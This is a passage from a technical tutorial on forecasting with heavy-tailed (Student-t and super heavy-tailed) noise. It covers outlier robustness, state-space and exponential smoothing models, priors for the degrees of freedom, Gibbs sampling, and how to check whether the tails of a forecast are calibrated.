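These theorems describe outliers that are infinitely far away. Gagnon notes that moderately distant observations keep some influence because it is unclear whether they are outliers. Clyde's lecture gives a real example, a regression of men's body fat on their abdomen measurement in which one man, case 39, is an outlier. With ordinary least squares, the 95% interval for the slope is 0.575 to 0.688 on the full data and 0.614 to 0.729 without case 39. A Student-t model with ν = 9 gives 0.602 to 0.718 on the full data. It removes about 70% of the outlier's effect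 on the slope, and nobody has to decide whether to exclude him.

### Alternatives to Student-t noise

Even heavier tails can give whole robustness. The two 2016 papers use "super heavy-tailed" noise, whose density falls roughly as 1/|z| divided by a power of log|z|. Gagnon's example is the log-Pareto-tailed normal, which matches the Gaussian exactly in the centre and switches to these tails at a chosen point. As an outlier moves away, no factor of σ remains, so the posterior converges to the one without the outlier. The theorem holds if outliers make up at most half of the data.

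Gagnon recommends noise of this type for regression but acknowledges drawbacks. The density has a kink where the tails begin, which can slow simulation, and the convenient scale-mixture methods for the Student-t do not apply. In some situations, the gain over a Student-t with ν around 4 is also insignificant.

Super heavy-tailed noise causes a further problem in forecasting, because the same noise distribution also generates the forecast. It has no finite mean or variance. If the tails start where the central 95% of a standard normal ends, the half-width of a 99.9% interval is 11σ, compared with 8.6σ for the Student-t with ν = 4. At 99.99% it is about 156σ, compared with 15.5σ. Noise that works well for estimating a slope can therefore give absurdly wide forecast intervals at high coverage levels. A forecaster could estimate the coefficients with super heavy tails and use another distribution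 for future noise, but the forecast distribution would then no longer come from a single model.

Tak, Ellis and Ghosh (2017), in *Robust and Accurate Inference via a Mixture of Gaussian and Student's t*, propose a model that gives each observation either Gaussian or Student-t noise, with a hidden indicator of which it has. In one test, they took 20 draws from a standard normal and replaced the last with the value 10. Under Gaussian noise, the posterior for the mean shifted away from the true value. It hardly moved under the mixture or under Student-t noise with ν = 4, and the mixture's posterior was the narrower of the two. The indicators also provide an estimated probability that each observation is an outlier.

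The mixture's results are sensitive to the prior on the share of outliers. With 20 observations, 20% of them outliers, a strong prior that outliers are rare can lead the model to treat them as Gaussian, which biases the estimate again. Tak and colleagues recommend a uniform prior for samples of fewer than 30. On such short series, the mixture loses much of its advantage over plain Student-t noise.

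### Outliers as explanatory variables

The robustness theorems assume that the explanatory variables stay fixed while the outcomes move to infinity. An autoregression predicts each value from earlier ones, so an extreme value is first an outcome and then, one month later, an explanatory variable. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution more generally that the theory they review does not begin to cover models as complex as those in routine use.

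In the earlier series, each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise with σ = 1. If a clerk mistakenly adds 10 to one of 100 values, the next forecast is about 8 too high. The mistake also lowers the estimated coefficient, because the following month pairs an extreme explanatory value with an outcome that does not match it. A typical Gaussian estimate drops from 0.8 to about 0.59. With Student-t noise, ν = 4 and σ fixed at 1, it drops to about 0.77.

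The Student-t estimate is much better, but the mistake still influences it. As the mistake grows, the weight w shrinks, but the explanatory variable grows and multiplies the weighted residual, so the pull on the coefficient approaches a constant instead of zero. A genuine shock of the same size does not distort the coefficient this way, because the next value would be near 8, as the coefficient of 0.8 predicts. VARs have the same weakness in every equation, which mattered for their coefficients during the pandemic.

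### Observation noise and state noise

A state-space model separates temporary errors from lasting changes. In its simplest form, it has a hidden level μ_t and two noise terms:

y_t = μ_t + e_t (observation noise)

μ_t = μ_{t−1} + u_t (state noise)

Observation noise affects a single reading, while state noise moves the level permanently. The forecaster can give either one a heavy-tailed distribution, and that choice determines how the model responds to a sudden jump.

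In the earlier example, a town's electricity demand jumps from 100 to 130. If last month's level was exactly 100, and the observation noise and state noise are Gaussian with scales 2 and 1, the Kalman filter, the standard updating method, divides the jump between them in proportion to their variances. The level receives 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of the jump and moves to 106, which is too high if the jump was a typing mistake and too low if it came from a new smelter.

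If the observation noise is Student-t with ν = 4 and the state noise stays Gaussian, the most probable level is 100.2, because the model attributes almost all of the jump to a one-off error in the reading. If instead the state noise is Student-t and the observation noise is Gaussian, the most probable level is 129.3, so the forecast follows the jump almost completely. The first model is right for the typing mistake and the second for the smelter. After a typing mistake, the second model's next forecast would be about 29 too high.

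Both noise terms can also be Student-t. For a very large jump, the odds that the level moved are approximately the ratio of the two scales raised to the power ν, here (1/2)⁴ or 1 to 16. The posterior for the level has one peak near 100, with about 94% of the probability, and another near 130, with about 6%. These two peaks reflect a forecaster's uncertainty after a single surprising observation. A second reading near 130 would change the odds to more than 1,000 to 1 in favour of a new level, while a reading near 100 would confirm the one-off error. The ordinary Kalman filter cannot represent two peaks, because it keeps only a mean and a variance, so the model requires simulation or an approximation. Tak and colleagues cite robust versions of the filter based on scale mixtures from as early as 1989.

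### The level update in exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing has only one noise term, so it cannot separate temporary and lasting changes in this way. The level update described earlier can be rewritten as

l_t = αy_t + (1 − α)l_{t−1}

This formula is linear in y_t and does not involve the noise distribution, so an outlier of size J moves the level by αJ, whatever the values of J and ν. With α = 0.3 and an outlier of 30, the next forecast is 9 too high, the one after that 6.3, then 4.4, and so on. These errors add up to 30, the size of the outlier, for any α between 0 and 1. A smaller α spreads them over more months.

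Student-t noise therefore gives the estimates of α and the other parameters limited protection, but it does not protect the level itself. Under Gaussian noise, a one-off outlier lowers the estimate of α, because a high α causes larger errors in the following months. For an outlier of 15 scale units, those errors lower the Gaussian log-likelihood at α = 0.3 by 13.9 relative to α = 0.1. With Student-t noise and ν = 4, the difference is 5.6. This still favours the lower α considerably, because the errors after the outlier at α = 0.3 are 4.5, 3.2 and 2.2 scale units, and errors of that size have nearly the strongest influence on the estimates under Student-t noise.

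To protect the level as well, the forecaster has to change the update, for example by capping the forecast error that enters it. Smyl and colleagues list several robust versions of exponential smoothing, the earliest from 1992.

### When the outlier is a level shift

Any method that ignores a large error will respond slowly if that error turns out to be the start of a new level. Suppose the smelter has opened and every reading from now on is exactly 130. The table shows the most probable current level in the three state-space models, with the same scales as before and ν = 4 for the Student-t terms:

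| Readings at 130 | Both Gaussian | Student-t observation noise | Student-t state noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106.0 | 100.2 | 129.3 |
| 3 | 119.4 | 101.0 | 129.8 |
| 6 | 127.5 | 103.9 | 129.9 |
| 9 | 129.4 | 110.4 | 129.9 |
| 12 | 129.9 | 129.4 | 129.9 |

With Student-t observation noise, the model still estimates the level at about 104 after six months of readings at 130. Gaussian state noise makes a sudden rise of 30 almost impossible, so a run of outliers remains the more probable explanation. After about ten months, there are enough high readings to make a rise more probable, and the estimate switches to the new level. The forecasts are much too low until then, whereas the purely Gaussian model is within three units of the new level after six months.

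In exponential smoothing, the level moves by α times the error under either noise model. After a level shift, it therefore takes seven months to close 90% of the gap with α = 0.3 and 22 months with α = 0.1. A level shift in the past data is evidence for a higher α, but Student-t noise weakens that evidence. For a shift of 15 scale units, the Gaussian log-likelihood is 371 higher with α = 0.3 than with α = 0.1. With Student-t noise and ν = 4, the difference is only 81. In a series with several shifts, a Student-t model may therefore have a lower fitted α than a Gaussian one and adapt more slowly to the next shift. Capping the errors in the update slows adaptation further, because the cap also applies to the first errors after a genuine shift.

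## Choosing the degrees of freedom and fitting the model

A forecaster can first fit the Gaussian model and examine its residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values. The residuals may suggest heavy tails, but in a short series they are rarely conclusive, so the choice of the degrees of freedom ν, or of a prior for it, still matters.

### Residuals of a Gaussian model

A quantile plot shows the sorted residuals against the values expected in a Gaussian sample of the same size. Gaussian residuals lie close to a straight line. With heavy tails, the largest residuals lie above the line and the most negative lie below it. The plot does not show the order of the observations, so a series with changing volatility can give the same picture as one with independent heavy-tailed noise.

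Counting large residuals is simpler but unreliable in short series. In a series of 100 observations, the expected number of errors beyond three standard deviations is 0.27 for Gaussian noise and 1.3 for Student-t noise with ν = 4 and the same variance. About a quarter of the Gaussian series contain at least one such error, and about a quarter of the Student-t series contain none.

Outliers also inflate the standard deviation used to judge them. In the earlier example with the values 9, 10, 10, 11 and 30, the obvious outlier is only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. With n observations and a constant mean, no residual can exceed (n − 1)/√n standard deviations, which is 2.8 for n = 10. A rule that flags residuals beyond three standard deviations would therefore never flag an outlier in a series that short.

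A model with many coefficients can fit outliers so closely that they no longer leave large residuals. *Robust Regression with Student's T* (Ng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 210 observations with Student-t noise at ν = 2 and fitted regressions with different numbers of coefficients. With 40 or 80 coefficients, fixing ν at 3 or 4 gave the most accurate coefficient estimates. With 120, the best value was 7, because the model had fitted many of the extreme values. A large VAR can overfit outliers in the same way, although a prior that pulls its coefficients towards simple values reduces the risk.

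The forecaster should also plot the absolute residuals over time. Long stretches of large residuals suggest changing volatility, and a run of residuals with the same sign suggests a level shift. In an autoregression, two large residuals in a row may come from a single mistyped value.

Kurtosis gives a single-number version of the quantile plot. If K is the kurtosis of the Gaussian model's residuals, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to 1/ν, measured at the Gaussian limit, is

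n(K − 3)/4

When K is below 3, moving slightly from the Gaussian toward a Student-t makes the fit worse, and maximum likelihood may give no finite estimate of ν. Ng and colleagues use an equivalent condition, from a 2008 paper by Fonseca, Ferreira and Migon, to identify data sets where estimation is likely to fail. A single data-entry error can raise K far above 3.

### How much data it takes to detect heavy tails

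Lopes and Polson (2016), in *Particle Learning for Fat-Tailed Distributions*, compare the two kinds of noise with a Bayes factor that they update after every observation:

BF_{T+1} = BF_T × p(y_{T+1} | past, Student-t) / p(y_{T+1} | past, Gaussian)

Each new observation multiplies the Bayes factor by the ratio of the Student-t forecast density to the Gaussian forecast density at the observed value. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is therefore a running total of the log ratios, and its average growth per observation determines how much data the comparison needs. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

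The table gives the average number of observations needed for a log Bayes factor of 5, or odds of about 150 to 1. The first and third columns of results are Lopes and Polson's figures for a known scale σ, equal in both models. Recalculating the divergences shows that the caption in their paper swaps these two sets of numbers. The middle column is a new calculation that gives the Gaussian the same variance as the Student-t, as would happen if the Gaussian were fitted to a long series.

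| ν | Student-t data to reject the Gaussian, same σ | Student-t data to reject the Gaussian, same variance | Gaussian data to reject the Student-t, same σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 | 60 | 108 |
| 10 | 220 | 540 | 446 |
| 20 | 1,009 | 2,400 | 1,473 |

The middle column is the most relevant to forecasting because σ is rarely known. With monthly data, noise with ν = 4 takes about five years to detect, and noise with ν = 20 takes about 200 years. When the noise is close to Gaussian, the difference between the log densities is roughly proportional to 1/ν and the average evidence per observation is roughly proportional to 1/ν², so detecting noise with twice the ν takes about four times as much data. Large errors, which are informative, are also much rarer at higher ν. An error of more than four standard deviations occurs about once in 210 observations for ν = 4 and once in 2,400 for ν = 20.

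Individual observations contribute very unequally to these averages. With σ = 1 and ν = 4, an observation at the centre lowers the log Bayes factor by 0.06, and one at two scale units raises it by 0.2. An observation at six scale units raises it by 12, more than twice the threshold, so a single uncorrected typing mistake can produce "strong evidence" for heavy tails.

Estimating ν takes more data than rejecting Gaussian noise does. Lopes and Polson simulated series with ν = 4 and found that after 200 observations the posterior still gave noticeable probability to values above 10 under a uniform prior. Under a prior that favours small values, the posterior was concentrated around 4 after about 500 observations.

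### Fixing or estimating ν

Ng and colleagues compared how accurately regression coefficients were estimated when ν was fixed and when it was estimated, using 500 simulated data sets for each setting. With 21 observations and a true ν of 2, fixing ν at 3 was most accurate, and estimating it was nearly as good. With Gaussian noise, least squares was best, and estimating ν again came close. So neither approach has a large advantage when the number of coefficients is small relative to the number of observations.

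Estimates of ν became unreliable when the model had many coefficients. With 300 observations and a true ν of 2, the maximum-likelihood estimate had a typical error of about 0.34 with up to 20 coefficients and 1.68 with 80. The peak of the posterior under a Jeffreys prior was just as inaccurate, but adjusting the likelihood for the estimation of the coefficients reduced the error to 0.91. A full Bayesian fit should also help because it averages over the coefficients, but Ng and colleagues tested only posterior peaks.

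A model with well-estimated coefficients can still give poor forecast intervals. Fits with ν = 4 and ν = 10 may give nearly the same predicted value, but at equal variance the half-width of the 99.9% interval is 6.1 standard deviations for ν = 4 and 4.1 for ν = 10. With fewer than about 100 observations, a forecaster who needs such intervals should calculate them for several values of ν, such as 4, 8 and 20. If the intervals differ too much for the decision at hand, the series is too short to choose ν, and the forecaster needs evidence from similar series or earlier data.

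For longer series, it is usually better to estimate ν with a sensible prior than to fix it. The forecast then averages over the plausible values of ν. Its far tails depend most on the smallest values in the posterior, even when these have little probability.

### Priors for ν

As the degrees of freedom ν grow, the likelihood approaches the Gaussian likelihood and does not fall to zero. A flat prior with no upper limit therefore gives a posterior that cannot be normalized. A uniform prior on a finite range avoids this but makes the result depend on the upper limit. In Lopes and Polson's simulations with ν = 4, estimates of ν under their uniform prior were much too high for series of up to 100 observations and still slightly biased upward at 500.

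The exponential prior, which Geweke introduced for this model in 1993, is

p(ν) = b·e^(−bν)

with mean 1/b. Chiu, Mumtaz and Pinter (2015), in *Forecasting with VAR Models*, use a mean of 20 and also try 50. A gamma prior with shape 2 is

p(ν) = b²ν·e^(−bν)

The prior density falls to zero at ν = 0, so it gives less probability to extremely heavy tails. A common choice is b = 0.1, which also gives a mean of 20.

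Both priors fall exponentially and give little probability to nearly Gaussian noise. Juárez and Steel's 2010 prior falls more slowly. *Penalising model component complexity* (2014) describes it as having no integer moments, so even its mean is infinite. A gamma prior with an uncertain rate b has this property. If b has an exponential distribution with rate k, averaging over it gives

p(ν) = 2kν/(ν + k)³

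The Jeffreys priors of Fonseca, Ferreira and Migon come from the Fisher information, which measures how much the data can reveal about each parameter. Vallejos and Steel (2013), in *On posterior propriety for the Student-t linear regression model under Jeffreys priors*, write the part of the "independence" version that depends on ν as

p(ν) ∝ √(ν/(ν+3)) · √(ψ′(ν/2) − ψ′((ν+1)/2) − 2(ν+3)/(ν(ν+1)²))

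where ψ′ is the trigamma function, the second derivative of log Γ. This prior falls as 1/ν² for large ν, but most of its probability is at very small values.

A penalised-complexity prior treats the Gaussian as the simple model and penalises distance from it. *Penalising model component complexity* defines the distance as d(ν) = √(2·KL), where KL is the divergence of the Student-t from a Gaussian with the same variance. This is the same average evidence per observation that determines the middle column of the earlier table. An exponential prior on d gives

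p(ν) = r·e^(−r·d(ν)) · |d′(ν)|, for ν above 2

The forecaster sets r by choosing a value U and the probability α that ν is below it, which gives r = −log(α)/d(U).

The next table compares how much probability the priors give to different ranges of ν:

| Prior | ν below 2 | ν above 30 | ν above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 20 | 9.5% | 22% | 0.7% |
| Gamma, shape 2, b = 0.1 | 1.8% | 20% | 0.05% |
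| Gamma with uncertain rate, k = 7 | 4.9% | 34% | 13% |
| Independence Jeffreys | 74% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Penalised complexity, U = 10, α = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 6% |

*Penalising model component complexity* proves that any prior with a finite mean for ν has zero density at zero distance from the Gaussian. Such a prior tends to pull the posterior away from the Gaussian even when the noise is Gaussian. In the paper's simulations with 100 observations, the posterior under an exponential prior depended largely on the prior mean and was almost the same whether the true ν was 5 or 100. For nearly Gaussian data, the prior still had a strong influence with 10,000 observations. In some simulations, the 95% posterior intervals for ν under exponential priors never contained the true value, whereas those under penalised-complexity priors contained it at least 90% of the time.

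That test measures how well the priors recover ν, but a model can forecast well without recovering it accurately. If the noise is Gaussian but the fitted ν is 20, then at equal variance the 99% interval is about 5% too wide and the 99.9% interval is about 11% too wide. The prior matters more when a short series leaves both ν = 4 and ν = 20 plausible.

Lopes and Polson prefer the independence Jeffreys prior, which gave less biased estimates than the uniform prior in their simulations. But the true ν in those simulations was 4, which gives an advantage to a prior that favours small values. A penalised-complexity prior, or a gamma prior with an uncertain rate, is a better starting point for a forecaster who considers Gaussian noise a serious possibility.

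### A lower bound on ν

Very small values of ν can make the posterior improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite. Vallejos and Steel show that this happens with the other Jeffreys prior, the "Jeffreys-rule" version, and correct an earlier claim that it was safe. With n observations and p coefficients, the problem arises for ν up to

p/(n − p)

With 100 observations and 20 coefficients, this limit is 0.25. The p coefficients can fit p observations exactly, so σ can shrink towards zero. Each of the other n − p observations then contributes a factor σ^ν, as distant outliers did in the robustness formula. If ν is too small, these factors can't offset the growth of the Jeffreys-rule prior near σ = 0. The independence Jeffreys prior grows more slowly near zero and gives a proper posterior.

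Repeated values can cause a similar problem at larger ν. Suppose a central bank leaves its interest rate unchanged in 60 of 100 months and the model predicts no change each month. Sixty residuals are exactly zero, and if ν is below 60/40 = 1.5, the likelihood grows without limit as σ shrinks toward zero. The fit then describes the unchanged months almost perfectly and treats every rate change as an outlier.

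The forecast averages over the posterior for ν, so it has no mean if the posterior puts any probability on ν ≤ 1, and no finite variance if it puts any on ν ≤ 2. A lower bound of exactly 2 does not guarantee a finite variance, because the average of ν/(ν − 2) can still be infinite when ν can be arbitrarily close to 2. A forecaster who needs a finite variance should set the bound clearly above 2, for example at 2.5. A lower bound of 1, as in the uniform prior from 1 to 40 that Tak and colleagues use, is enough for medians and quantiles.

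### The scale mixture and the Gibbs sampler

Student-t noise is equivalent to Gaussian noise whose variance changes at random with every observation:

e_t = σ·√λ_t·ε_t, with ε_t standard normal and λ_t ~ IG(ν/2, ν/2)

IG is the inverse gamma distribution. Most λ_t are around 1, but occasionally one is much larger and produces a large error. This form is useful because, once the λ_t are known, the model is an ordinary Gaussian regression with unequal variances.

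A Gibbs sampler takes advantage of this by drawing each group of unknowns in turn, given the current values of the others. For a regression with coefficients β, a flat prior on β and a prior proportional to 1/σ² on σ², one round has four steps:

1. Draw each observation's variance multiplier. With r_t = (y_t − x_t′β)/σ, draw λ_t from IG((ν + 1)/2, (ν + r_t²)/2). The average of 1/λ_t is the weight w from the discussion of outliers.
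2. Draw the coefficients by weighted regression. Each observation has weight 1/λ_t. If W is the diagonal matrix of these weights, draw β from a normal distribution with mean (X′WX)⁻¹X′Wy and variance σ²(X′WX)⁻¹.
3. Draw the scale. Draw σ² from IG(n/2, S/2), where S is the sum of (y_t − x_t′β)²/λ_t.
4. Draw the degrees of freedom from the density proportional to p(ν) · [(ν/2)^(ν/2)/Γ(ν/2)]ⁿ · exp(−(ν/2)·Σ(log λ_t + 1/λ_t)).

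The sampler repeats the round thousands of times and discards the early draws.

The density in step 4 is not standard. Chiu and colleagues propose a small random change to ν and accept or reject it with a Metropolis–Hastings step, tuned to accept about 40% of proposals. Smyl and colleagues draw ν from a grid of values and found that restricting it this way had little effect on performance.

Tak and colleagues point out that this makes an existing Gaussian Gibbs sampler easy to convert. The forecaster multiplies each observation's variance by its λ_t, keeps the original steps, and adds draws for λ_t and ν. Exponential smoothing takes more work because its smoothing parameters are not regression coefficients. Smyl and colleagues draw them in a separate Metropolis–Hastings step.

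In Stan, the user writes the Student-t density directly, without a scale mixture, and Stan samples all the parameters together, using the slope of the log posterior to choose its moves. This avoids n additional unknowns and makes the model easy to change. Smyl and colleagues found their purpose-built Gibbs sampler roughly ten times faster than Stan, but for this speed they had to drop the part of their model that lets σ grow with the level of the series. In Stan, their average run time was 368 seconds with Student-t noise and 298 seconds with Gaussian noise.

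Stan therefore suits a few series or a model still in development, while a Gibbs sampler suits a settled model that the forecaster refits often. Lopes and Polson's particle learning avoids the full refit. It keeps thousands of possible parameter values, favours those that predicted the latest observation well, and updates them. On 937 daily exchange rates, its final estimate of ν agreed with a conventional sampler's, although simulation errors can accumulate in longer series.

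### One or several tail parameters in a VAR

In a VAR, the series can share one variance multiplier each month or have separate ones. A shared multiplier gives the multivariate Student-t distribution, with the same ν for every series. Chiu and colleagues instead give each equation its own multipliers and its own ν.

The choice determines how an outlier in one series affects the others. Suppose three series have uncorrelated noise with ν = 4, and their standardised residuals in one month are 10, 1 and 1. With separate multipliers, the weights are 0.05, 1 and 1, so only the outlier loses influence. With a shared multiplier, the weight for the whole month is

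(ν + 3)/(ν + 10² + 1² + 1²) = 7/106 = 0.07

The model then discards nearly all the information in the two ordinary values. This is wasteful if the outlier is a typing mistake in one series, but more appropriate if a crisis has disrupted all three.

The choice between a shared multiplier and separate ones also changes the predicted frequency of extreme errors in several series at once. For two monthly series with uncorrelated noise and ν = 4, both have errors of more than four standard deviations in the same month about once a century with a shared multiplier, compared with about once in 3,600 years with separate multipliers. The forecast for each series alone is the same in both cases, so checking the series one at a time would not reveal the difference.

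Separate multipliers let tail weight vary across series, as Chiu and colleagues' estimates suggest it should. But the model applies them to shocks it has made uncorrelated by putting the series in a fixed order, so the results can depend on that order. Chiu and colleagues tried other orders and still found heavy tails for industrial production and share prices. For joint forecasts, such as the chance that output and share prices collapse together, a shared multiplier is the safer starting point if the series have had extreme values in the same months.

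### Simulating forecasts and choosing a point forecast

For each simulated path of the next 12 months, the forecaster takes one posterior draw of the coefficients, σ and ν and keeps it throughout. For each month, the steps are:

1. Draw a new λ from IG(ν/2, ν/2) and a standard normal ε.
2. Calculate the noise σ·√λ·ε and add it to the predicted part.
3. Feed the result back into the model as the latest observation and move on to the next month.

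The fitted λ_t describe past observations, so the simulation should not reuse them. When several series share a multiplier, each month needs one λ for all the series. Smyl and colleagues simulate about 5,000 paths, then use percentiles of those paths as the interval endpoints and the median as the point forecast.

The average of the paths is a risky alternative to the median when ν may be small. If ν = 1, the average of 5,000 draws is no more stable than a single draw. The draw farthest from the centre is typically about 4,600σ away and by itself moves the average by about 0.9σ, while the median has a simulation error of about 0.02σ. At ν = 4, the two are almost equally precise. With Gaussian noise, the median's simulation error is about 25% larger than the average's, which a few thousand more paths can correct.

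In a linear model, the mean and median of the noise are both zero when ν is above 1, so the forecaster can avoid most of the simulation error by averaging forecasts computed without future noise. In a nonlinear model, such as Smyl and colleagues' trend, an extreme draw can change all later growth, and the mean may differ from the median even with unlimited simulated paths. Chiu and colleagues use the mean of the forecast distribution, and some of their UK point forecasts from a Student-t VAR were very poor.

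When forecast distributions are skewed, the sum of the monthly medians may not equal the median of annual sales, so the forecaster should add up the months in each sampled path and then take the median of the totals.

### Signs of a failed fit

If the posterior for ν piles up at its lower bound, the forecaster should look for typing mistakes, repeated values and changing volatility before accepting such heavy tails. A pile-up at an upper bound usually means Gaussian noise would do as well. A posterior that looks much like the prior means the data contain little information about ν. Refitting with a different prior shows how much the choice of prior matters. When Chiu and colleagues raised their prior mean for ν from 20 to 50, the accuracy of their forecast distributions for industrial production and share prices changed little on average.

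A sampler mixes poorly when it moves so slowly that its draws do not represent the posterior. Lopes and Polson warn that samplers can have difficulty leaving low values of ν. In the Gibbs sampler, small ν produces widely varying λ_t, which make small ν more likely in the next round. Starting runs from different values of ν, such as 3 and 30, will often reveal the problem. Drawing ν directly from the Student-t likelihood, just before drawing the λ_t, usually helps because the new ν then does not depend on the old λ_t.

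Optimisers can fail, sometimes without warning. With 100 observations, 60 coefficients and a true ν of 2, Ng and colleagues' optimisation stopped with an error in about 67% of attempts. The software also sometimes reported success when it had not found the maximum. Plotting the likelihood or posterior over a range of ν is a simple way to check the result.

The forecaster should also check whether a few extreme draws dominate the average of the simulated paths. They do if removing the most extreme 1% at each end changes the average noticeably. In that case the median will give a stable point forecast, but the forecaster should still find out whether the extreme paths come from plausible shocks, a very small ν or coefficients that make the series explode.

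## Checking whether the tails are calibrated

A forecaster can check the tails of a forecast distribution by counting how often outcomes fall beyond its extreme quantiles and comparing that frequency with the forecast probability. Such outcomes are rare even when the model is badly wrong, so one monthly series usually has too few for a firm answer. Scoring every forecast helps, but some scores are barely affected by the tails and others can depend almost entirely on a single event.

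The forecaster fits the model to the data up to a given month, stores the forecast distribution for the next month, adds that month's observation, and repeats until the series ends, so that no forecast is tested on data used to fit it. The Gaussian and Student-t versions should forecast the same months and differ only in their noise distribution.

### Coverage and the probability integral transform

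A sensible first check is to compute the share of outcomes inside the 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% intervals, counting misses above and below separately. If the noise is Gaussian and the forecasts are too low by 0.3 standard deviations, 4.8% of outcomes fall above the 95% interval and 1.2% fall below it. The total of 6.0% is close to the expected 5%, so the bias is easy to miss without the separate counts.

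The probability integral transform, or PIT, covers all levels at once. It is the forecast probability of a value no higher than the outcome:

u_t = F_t(y_t)

where F_t is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its histogram is flat. An outcome outside the 99% interval has a u below 0.005 or above 0.995.

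The table shows results for two wrong models. The first is the Gaussian model from the earlier example with occasional shocks, which has the correct variance. The second is a Student-t model with ν fixed at 4, applied to Gaussian noise. When this model is fitted to a long series, its σ is 0.83 times the noise's standard deviation. The ranges above 0.5 mirror those below.

| Range of u | Calibrated | Gaussian model, noise with shocks | Student-t model, Gaussian noise |
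|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.005 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.006% |
| 0.005 to 0.1 | 9.5% | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 10% | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 10% | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10% | 14.1% | 8.9% |

Too many outcomes fall in the centre and at the extremes of the Gaussian model's forecast distribution, but a histogram with ten bars shows only the excess in the centre. Each outer bar holds 4.5% of outcomes instead of 10%, which makes the forecast look too wide, even though those bars include the surplus of extreme outcomes.

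Only about one outcome in 7,700 falls outside the Student-t model's 99% interval, instead of one in 100, but the model's histogram is nearly flat, so most forecasters would accept it. In both cases, the forecaster has to count the outermost values of u separately. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) points out more generally that no single check reveals everything about a model's predictions.

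With simulated forecasts, u is the share of draws at or below the outcome. If the outcome exceeds all the draws, u is 1, however far above them the outcome is. For one-step forecasts, it is better to calculate the exact Student-t probability for each posterior draw of the parameters and average the results.

### How many forecasts a coverage test needs

In the example with shocks, 2.2% of outcomes fall outside the Gaussian model's 99% interval. In 100 forecasts, that means about two misses, compared with about one for a calibrated model, and chance can easily produce that difference. The next table uses a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level, which rejects the model if a calibrated one would have less than a 5% chance of producing at least as many misses.

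| Forecasts | Expected misses if calibrated | Expected misses at 2.2% | Misses needed to reject | Chance of rejecting at 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.2 | 4 | 18% |
| 500 | 5 | 11 | 10 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22 | 16 | 92% |

With monthly data, 500 forecasts take about 42 years, and even then the test overlooks the problem a third of the time.

The same Gaussian model is much easier to reject by checking its 80% interval. That interval covers 91% of outcomes, so 100 forecasts produce about nine misses instead of 20. A test for too few misses at the 5% significance level detects this about 94% of the time. Overly wide intervals at moderate levels like this can therefore be the first sign of heavy-tailed noise, long before there are enough extreme outcomes to check the tails directly.

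Tails that are too heavy are harder to detect because the evidence is an absence of misses, or outcomes outside the forecast interval. Even a calibrated model has a 37% chance of no misses in 100 forecasts with 99% intervals. That chance doesn't fall below 5% until 299 forecasts.

Pooling many similar series increases the number of forecasts. But a crisis that affects 50 series in the same month may produce 50 misses from one event, so the binomial test would greatly overstate the evidence.

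### Overlapping forecasts

Forecasts several steps ahead raise a similar problem within one series. Suppose that each month a forecaster predicts the total for the next 12 months. The outcomes of 100 such forecasts cover only 111 months, or about nine separate years. One large shock is part of 12 consecutive totals and can put all of them outside their intervals.

If the monthly noise is independent and the forecasts are otherwise correct, the errors of two yearly totals that start j months apart have a correlation of 1 − j/12. This makes the variance of the average error about 12 times what it would be for independent forecasts, so 100 overlapping forecasts measure bias about as precisely as eight independent ones.

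The forecaster can keep only every twelfth forecast, which is simple but discards most of the data, or adjust the standard error for the overlap. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe the usual adjustment for comparing two models. For forecasts k steps ahead, the variance of the average score difference includes the autocovariances of those differences up to lag k − 1. With only nine years of data, these autocovariances can only be estimated roughly.

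### Testing the whole set of PIT values

Standard tests of whether the values of u are uniform assume that they are independent. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, examine values computed by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from all the others. These values are dependent because every prediction uses almost the same data. In their simulations with a correct model, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejected at most 0.2% of the time, and a test that rejects so rarely also misses real faults. For a time series, this method has the further drawback of using later data to predict earlier values.

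Tesso and Vehtari propose tests that tolerate the dependence. One of them turns each u into a p-value, p = 2·min(u, 1 − u), and then averages

tan((0.5 − p)π)

over all the observations. The average has approximately a standard Cauchy distribution in its tail, even when the p-values are correlated. For small p, the tangent is about 1/(πp), so one extreme outcome can dominate the result. An outcome 5.5 standard deviations from the centre of a Gaussian forecast has a p of about 4 in 100 million. It leads to rejection by itself, even among thousands of forecasts.

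This explains why, when Tesso and Vehtari fitted a Gaussian model to simulated Student-t data, the test detected the fault far better than existing methods. When the data had lighter tails than the model, the test's power fell to zero because no u came close enough to 0 or 1. A model with Student-t noise may therefore pass even if its tails are too heavy.

### Four scores and how they respond to the tails

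A score gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known, and forecasters compare two models by their average scores. The four common scores below are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. The forecast has density f and cumulative distribution function F, and 1{·} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

- Log score: log f(y). Higher is better.
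- CRPS: ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz. Lower is better.
- Quantile score at level q, for a forecast quantile x: (q − 1{y < x})·(y − x). Lower is better.
- Interval score for an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − a: (u − l) + (2/a)·(l − y)·1{y < l} + (2/a)·(y − u)·1{y > u}. Lower is better.

The interval score is 2/a times the sum of the quantile scores for the interval's two ends. The CRPS is twice the quantile score averaged over all levels from 0 to 1, and extreme levels make up only a small part of that average.

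The next table compares a Student-t forecast (ν = 4) with a Gaussian forecast of the same variance. Positive numbers mean the Student-t forecast scores better.

| Outcome, in standard deviations from the centre | Log score | CRPS | 99% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.28 | +0.05 | −1.4 |
| 1 | −0.23 | −0.03 | −1.4 |
| 3 | +0.52 | −0.06 | +83 |
| 5.5 | +8.5 | −0.05 | +135 |
| 10 | +40 | −0.04 | +135 |

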